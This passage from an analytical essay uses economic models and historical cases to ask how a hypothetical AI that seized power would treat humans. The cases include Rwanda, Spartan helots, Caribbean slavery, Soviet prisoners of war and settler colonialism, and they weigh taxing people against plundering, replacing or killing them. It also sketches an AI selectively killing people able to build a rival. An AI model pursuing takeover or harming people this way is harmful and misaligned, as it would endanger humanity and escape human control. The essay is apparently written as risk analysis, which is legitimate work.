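If an AI of this kind did come to power, it might tax rather than plunder. In the original example, taxing brings in a total of 40 after one period, 80 after two and 120 after three, while stealing brings in 100, 110 and 120. From the fourth period on, the total from taxing is higher. Thornley's AI ignores how likely it is to last for each length of time, so its choice depends on how much weight it gives each one. If it gave equal weight to lifespans of one to ten periods, taxing would score 2,200 and stealing 1,450. If it considered only lifespans of one to three periods, stealing would score 330 and taxing 240. An AI that gave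 enough weight to long lifespans would keep taxing even when it was about to lose power, whereas the FDLR began to pillage at that point.

Thompson's warning does apply to an AI that values only the near future, provided it looks far enough ahead to benefit from plunder. The FDLR's raiders left heavy goods behind because they had only half an hour, and an AI that cared only about the next half hour could hardly turn a city into paperclips. An AI that cared only about the next year might have enough time, and it would have little reason to leave people anything to live on the year after. Developers who shortened an AI's horizon from centuries to a year could therefore make it more destructive if it gained power, while a much shorter horizon might make it nearly harmless.

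Whether training an AI to be short-sighted is worthwhile also depends on how much it reduces the chance of a takeover. If being plundered is three times as bad for people as being taxed, the training does more good than harm only if it cuts that chance by more than two thirds. This assumes that a patient AI would tax people. If a patient AI would instead replace them with machines, people would be better off under a short-sighted AI that robbed them but left them alive.

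## When human rulers exterminated, and what carries over to AI

In the examples so far, an AI removes people if machines can get more out of the same land and energy, or if people might overthrow it. No human ruler has had such machines. But some rulers have lived on income that took few workers to produce, and others could easily bring in replacement workers. If those were the rulers who exterminated people, we would have more reason to fear an AI that didn't need us.

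Anderton and Brauer (2021), in *Mass Atrocities and Their Prevention*, count about 100 million deaths from mass atrocities since 1900, a figure they call conservative. Roughly 14 billion people have been alive since then, so by that count fewer than one in a hundred died this way. But most rulers in this period needed their subjects' work, so the low share is weak evidence of how rulers who didn't would act.

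### A model of mass killing

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, treat mass killing as a choice a group makes because it expects to gain. In their model, two groups first choose between war and peace. The winner then divides the country's income, which comes from natural resources and people's work, and may also kill members of the other group. Killing leaves fewer people to claim a share or rebel later, but also fewer to work.

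Suppose a country has 10 million people, and 4 million of them belong to the losing group. Oil brings in 100 million a year regardless of population, which is currently 10 per person. Each person's work brings in another 10 beyond upkeep, so an equal share of the total is 20. The constitution requires the rulers to give each member of the losing group at least 40% of an equal share, which is 8. The rulers then gain 2 a year from each member's work. The next two rows change the amount of oil and the value of people's work.

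| | Oil income per person | Each person produces | Each member of the losing group gets | Rulers' gain from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little oil | 10 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| More oil | 30 | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| More oil, more productive workers | 30 | 30 | 24 | +6 |

With more oil and the same workers, the rulers would be richer if the losing group did not exist. If the workers were more productive, the rulers would be poorer without that group. The example leaves out both the effort of killing people and the rebellions that killing them might prevent.

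Esteban and colleagues predict that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of income, labour produces little, institutions limit how unequally rulers can divide the income, and the population is polarised. In a polarised country, the losing group is large enough to claim much of the income and perhaps to win the next war.

They tested the model on data about countries and about individual ethnic groups, and both confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds. The group data matter because oil-rich countries may differ from others in many ways, such as government corruption, whereas ethnic groups in one country live under the same government. Ethnic hatred alone also can't easily explain the result, because it doesn't depend on what lies underground. But oil could lead to killing in other ways, for instance by paying for a larger army. The evidence therefore supports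 the prediction better than it supports the idea that rulers make this exact calculation. Many oil states also neglect their citizens without killing them.

### When forced sharing raises the incentive to kill

In the country with little oil, the rulers gain 2 from each member of the losing group. If foreign governments try to protect the group by making the rulers pay each member 60% of an equal share instead of 40%, each member gets 12 but still produces 10. The rulers then lose 2 on each member, or 8 million a year in total, which gives them a reason to get rid of the group.

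Killing some of the group would not help the rulers much. If they killed 1 million people, the 3 million survivors would share the same oil, and each could claim about 12.7. The rulers would still lose 8 million a year. To avoid the whole loss, they would have to kill or drive out everyone in the group.

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016), in *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, observe that mass killings are planned by groups in power, typically happen at the end of civil wars, and sometimes follow outside pressure. Rwanda fits this description. In August 1993, after almost three years of civil war, its government signed a peace agreement that promised the mainly Tutsi rebels posts in the government and 40% of the soldiers and half of the officers in a joint army. Hutu extremists who stood to lose power rejected the deal. The genocide they led began in April 1994 and killed more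 than half a million people, most of them Tutsi. Rwanda had no oil, but it was poor, land and government posts were worth fighting over, and the state gained little from most people's farm work.

Esteban and colleagues also warn against judging a threat of intervention without considering a country's economy and social divisions. If foreign armies promise to step in once the killing passes a certain level, they limit how many people the winner can kill, but groups then have less to fear from defeat and may be more willing to start a war.

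An AI that got most of its income from machines would be like the ruler of a country with an enormous amount of oil. Suppose its machines bring in 1,000 for each living person, while each person's work brings in 10. If the AI were forced to give each person 1% of an equal share of 1,010, it would pay out 10.1 and lose 0.1 for each person it kept alive. People who want AIs to share their wealth could reduce this danger by fixing the total amount instead of the amount per person. The AI would then save nothing by killing half of humanity, though it might still gain by killing everyone.

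Anyone strong enough to make an AI share power could presumably also punish it for killing, but outsiders do not always do both. Foreign governments pushed Rwanda's rulers to share power, and the United Nations sent about 2,500 soldiers to oversee the agreement. Two weeks after the genocide began, the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270.

### Workers who were hard or easy to replace

In ancient Sparta, citizens trained as soldiers and left the farming to helots, a conquered people tied to the land. The Spartan poet Tyrtaeus wrote that the conquered Messenians handed over half of what their fields produced. Herodotus counted seven helots for every Spartan soldier at the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. Sparta had no other farmers to replace them, and it exploited the Messenians for more than three centuries without exterminating them.

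The Spartans killed helots they feared. Thucydides writes that they once asked the helots to name those who had fought best for Sparta, promising to free the men named. The Spartans chose about 2,000, thinking that the men proudest of their courage would be the first to rebel, and soon afterwards made them all disappear. Plutarch writes that young Spartans went out at night to murder helots, and that officials declared war on the helots every year so that killing them would not be a religious offence. Both authors were outsiders, and modern historians doubt parts of these stories.

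An AI could do this with much better information, killing the people most likely to build a rival and taxing the rest. Its need for human workers would then protect most people, but not those it considered dangerous. The method works best when the ruler can do without the dangerous people's work. Sparta could grow barley without its brave helots, but an AI that still relied on people to run its chip factories might need the same engineers who could build its rival.

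For most of the eighteenth century, Caribbean sugar planters could replace their enslaved workers because slave ships kept bringing more. Suppose a planter drives an enslaved man brutally and gets 30 a year from him until the man dies after seven years. At a less deadly pace, the man would produce 20 a year for twenty years. The planter's average yearly profit depends on what he pays for the next person.

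| Price of a replacement | Deadly pace | Slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.9 | 17.5 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 10 |

Thompson's patient slave-owner, who keeps people healthy, corresponds to the planter in the second row. But the planter in the first row can be just as patient and still profit more by working people to death.

Historians estimate that slave ships landed about 2.3 million Africans in Britain's Caribbean colonies. When Britain ended slavery there in 1834, fewer than 700,000 people were enslaved. Early deaths and low birth rates account for most of the difference, though traders had also sold some captives on to Spanish colonies and some people had gained their freedom. Ships brought fewer than 400,000 Africans directly to mainland North America, where nearly 4 million people were enslaved by 1860.

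Cheap replacements were only part of the reason. Sugar was deadlier work than tobacco or cotton, and tropical diseases killed many people. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, which made replacements more expensive and gave planters more reason to keep people alive. But the ban did not quickly undo a system that planters had built around cheap replacements, and the number of enslaved people in Jamaica still fell from about 346,000 in 1817 to 311,000 in 1834.

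An AI waiting for its robots would have a similar reason to overwork people. If it expected to need someone for only seven more years, the deadly pace would bring it 210 and the slower pace 140. It would lose nothing when the person died, because a machine would be ready to take over.

### Soviet prisoners of war

The German army's treatment of its Soviet prisoners changed when Germany ran short of workers. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 expecting a quick victory, and at first did not plan to use captured soldiers as labour at home. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Treatment of Soviet POWs*, German leaders saw the prisoners as racially less valuable, as potential enemies and as obstacles to winning "living space". In October, officials drastically cut the prisoners' already inadequate rations, knowing that many would die.

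By then, a labour shortage was threatening the war effort. In a December 1941 leaflet, reproduced in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Labor Deployment of Soviet Prisoners of War*, the army high command explained how to make starving men fit for work. It told employers to heat the prisoners' quarters, let them dry their clothes, serve the hot meal in two parts and give them light work at first. It did not increase the food ration. In January 1942, Hitler authorised better treatment and rations rose slightly, according to the museum's *Forced Labor*.

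By February 1942, the German army had captured 3.4 million Soviet soldiers, and about 2 million of them (59%) had died in less than eight months. By the end of the war, it had captured 5.7 million, of whom 3.3 million had died. So of the 3.7 million prisoners who were still alive in February 1942 or were captured later, about 1.3 million (35%) died in just over three years. The comparison is rough, because many of the later prisoners escaped or left the camps to serve as German auxiliaries, but the death rate clearly fell after prisoners became useful.

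Conditions for Soviet prisoners remained terrible. Many businesses and camp commanders refused to improve conditions for people they considered racial enemies, and deaths from hunger and disease rose sharply again in 1943 and 1944. By contrast, only 3.6% of British and American prisoners died in German captivity, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War*. The need for labour helps to explain why deaths fell in 1942, but not why a Soviet prisoner was so much more likely to die than a British one.

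Germany also changed its policy too late to save the workers it wanted. About 400,000 prisoners died in November and December 1941 alone, after the labor shortage had become obvious. An AI that killed people because it expected its robots to be ready soon could make the same mistake and, unlike Germany, would have no later prisoners to replace the dead.

### Settlers who wanted land

On many colonial frontiers, settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people who lived there. Patrick Wolfe, a historian of colonialism, saw this as what sets settler colonialism apart. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) uses the term "elimination" for the process in which settlers dissolve the existing society and build their own on its land. Wolfe distinguishes elimination from genocide, although it has sometimes taken that form. Settlers can also drive people out,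 or absorb them until no separate society remains to claim the land.

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why settlers in the United States bought land from Indigenous peoples in some periods and fought for it in others. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, they concluded that the choice depended on the relative cost of buying and fighting. Anything that makes fighting cheaper for one side, such as better weapons, makes war more likely.

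Until about 1830, treaties with Indigenous peoples were frequent and battles rare, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*. The Independent Institute notes that the fur trade gave Europeans a reason to stay on good terms with their Indigenous neighbours, and that payments for Indigenous land had reached some $800 million by the twentieth century. But Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that battles outnumbered treaties in the three decades after 1840. It links the change to the standing army the United States created during its war with Mexico. Settlers who wanted land, who until then usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, could now leave the fighting to federal soldiers paid for partly by taxpayers elsewhere.

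Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object that a treaty does not show that settlers had been peaceful. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the Indigenous group chooses how strongly to resist. The settlers then offer a price, and if the group refuses it, there is war. The violence includes threats, as well as settlement that drives away game and spreads disease. Suppose a group would give up its land for no less than 30. If settlers spend 5 on burning crops and killing game, and the hungry survivors will then accept 10, the settlers save 15 and the result would still count as a trade.

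In 1835, after years of pressure from the state of Georgia, a small faction without authority from the Cherokee government signed a treaty selling the nation's land east of the Mississippi for $5 million. Soldiers later rounded up most of those who had stayed, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee died in the camps or on the way west.

An AI that wanted only land might buy it in this way while people could still resist. But people who sell their land need somewhere else to live. The Cherokee rebuilt their nation in what is now Oklahoma, and the United States later broke up most of that land too. If an AI kept expanding, people would eventually have nowhere left to move.

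California is closer to the case in which a ruler keeps people until it can replace them. Before 1848, its few thousand ranchers and colonists relied heavily on Indigenous workers, many of them unfree. After gold was discovered, the number of newcomers grew from roughly 15,000 to over 200,000 within about four years. Most of them wanted the rivers and valleys, and they could do the work themselves. The Indigenous population fell from about 150,000 in the mid-1840s to about 30,000 in 1870. Disease and hunger killed many people, but militias and vigilantes also killed thousands, and the state paid for some of their expeditions. Settlers still wanted some Indigenous labour, and an 1850 law let them force people into unpaid work, but this demand protected few Indigenous people once replacements were plentiful.

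Elsewhere, settlers left the inhabitants alone because they wanted different land. French farmers around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now eastern Canada, lived in unusual peace with the Mi'kmaq for more than a century. They farmed mostly on tidal marshes they had drained, so they took little of the forest and coast the Mi'kmaq depended on. In 1755, the British began to deport the French settlers, and they later gave the farms to others. Such coexistence can last a long time, but it can end when a stronger newcomer wants to use the land differently.

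### Killing workers during a labour shortage

The Holocaust is the clearest exception to the idea that useful people survive. In 1942, while Germany was short of labour and trying to get work out of its Soviet prisoners, the SS killed millions of Jews in occupied Poland. Germany kept some Jews alive for forced labour, but usually not for long. In November 1943, after prisoners revolted at the Treblinka and Sobibor killing centres, SS and police units shot more than 40,000 Jewish forced labourers around Lublin in two days.

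The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues that mass killing usually begins with a small group of powerful leaders, who use it to achieve their most important goals or to counter threats to their power. In *Final Solutions*, a review of Valentino's book of the same name, Stanton contrasts this with the traditional view that mass killing is the extreme result of irrational group hatred. Valentino's explanation does not depend on what the victims produced. On his account, the Nazis killed Jews because they believed in a Jewish conspiracy against Germany. A leader who believes in such a conspiracy, even an imaginary one, may think that killing is worth the loss of workers.

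Valentino's theory is hard to test because people who commit mass murder nearly always claim to have been in danger. If the killers only have to believe they are threatened, almost any massacre can count as a response to a threat. The theory also doesn't explain why the leaders held their beliefs, and in the Nazi case hatred of Jews is a large part of the answer.

This history does show a weakness in any argument that relies on the value of labour. Fear of revolt led both the Spartans and the SS to kill people who were working for them. In the earlier example, even a small yearly chance of being overthrown was enough to make a patient AI kill people who paid taxes. An AI would probably be better than the Spartans or the SS at telling real threats from imaginary ones, so it would be less likely to kill harmless people by mistake. However, people who can build AIs might be a real threat.

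The Holocaust also shows what can happen when a ruler wants to destroy a people as an end in itself. An AI that was indifferent to people would not want this. In that respect it would be more like the settlers, who mostly killed people to get something else. But Greenblatt's estimates include a small chance that AIs would actively want people dead, in which case being useful would not protect anyone.

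### How an AI differs from a human ruler

Every human ruler needed other people to carry out his orders, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that those people could refuse. But this protection has often been weak. Valentino finds that leaders often carry out mass killings without active support from most of society, so they need only enough people willing to kill. An AI with its own drones would not need people to do the killing.

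Human subordinates can also treat people worse than a ruler wants. The German high command wanted its prisoners fit for work, but many employers and camp commanders preferred to let them starve. Machines that obeyed an AI exactly would feed the people it wanted to keep and kill the rest if ordered to. An AI's treatment of people would therefore depend more closely on what it stood to gain than a human ruler's did.

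Some members of the ruling society have also taken the victims' side. Campaigners in Britain helped end the slave trade and then slavery, while sugar planters were still making money from it. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo show in an extension of their model that when activists make resistance easier for Indigenous people, settlers use less violence and the price settlers pay rises. People ruled by an AI would get this kind of help only if some other AIs cared about them and were powerful enough to make a difference.

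Human rulers also share a biology with their victims, so they want the same farmland. In 1941, for example, German planners wanted Soviet grain for their own soldiers and civilians. An AI does not eat, so it would not compete with people for food, though it might want the farmland for solar panels. Shared biology also limits how human rulers can kill. They can't poison the air or boil the oceans without dying themselves, or safely release a disease to which they have no immunity. An AI would not have this reason to avoid such methods.

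Settlers could sometimes eliminate an Indigenous people as a distinct group without killing its members, because settlers and Indigenous people could marry, have children and share a religion. Governments took Indigenous children from their families and put them in boarding schools to end their culture. This did great harm, but most of the children lived. An AI that wanted people's land could not absorb them into its own society in the same way, and they would still need food and a place to live.

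The most important difference is that rulers have only replaced people with other people. Planters bought captives from Africa, and California's newcomers did the work themselves. A ruler could destroy one group while relying on another, but no ruler could do without people altogether. Even the most murderous governments of the twentieth century needed tens of millions of workers.

History therefore can't show directly how a ruler with a complete substitute for human labour would behave, but it does show how treatment changed as partial substitutes became available. Helots were hard to replace and survived as a people, while enslaved workers in the Caribbean were easy to replace and died in huge numbers. Soviet prisoners died more slowly once Germany needed their labour, and Indigenous Californians lost most of whatever protection their labour had given them when the miners arrived. Each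 case has other explanations, and a few chosen examples are not a fair sample. But they fit the results of Esteban and colleagues' study of many countries, and suggest that an AI would treat people worse as machines took over their work.

### The people missing from the record

Olson's long record of autocrats who taxed their subjects leaves out the people whom conquerors killed. Suppose 100 peoples lose wars, and the victors tax 70 and exterminate 30. A century later, the 70 surviving peoples all pay taxes, and anyone who studies only them will conclude that conquerors never exterminate.

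Written records make this worse. A ruler who collects taxes for 200 years leaves ledgers, laws and palaces, while someone who wipes out a village in a week may leave only a layer of ash. If the victims had no writing, nobody may learn their name. For recent centuries the bias may be reversed, because historians write more about one genocide than about decades of tax collection. Esteban and colleagues largely avoid the problem by comparing countries and groups where mass killing happened with those where it didn't, but their data cover only recent decades.

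Hunter-gatherers whose land farmers wanted are the people most like humanity under a self-sufficient AI. Olson thought the simplest hunting and gathering peoples produced too little to be worth enslaving, but he did not ask what happened to them when farmers wanted their land. Twelve thousand years ago, nearly everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Some of their descendants took up farming or married into farming families, while others died of new diseases or in wars with farmers and herders. The few who still live mainly by hunting and gathering are mostly in deserts, dense forests and the Arctic, where farmers had little reason to settle.
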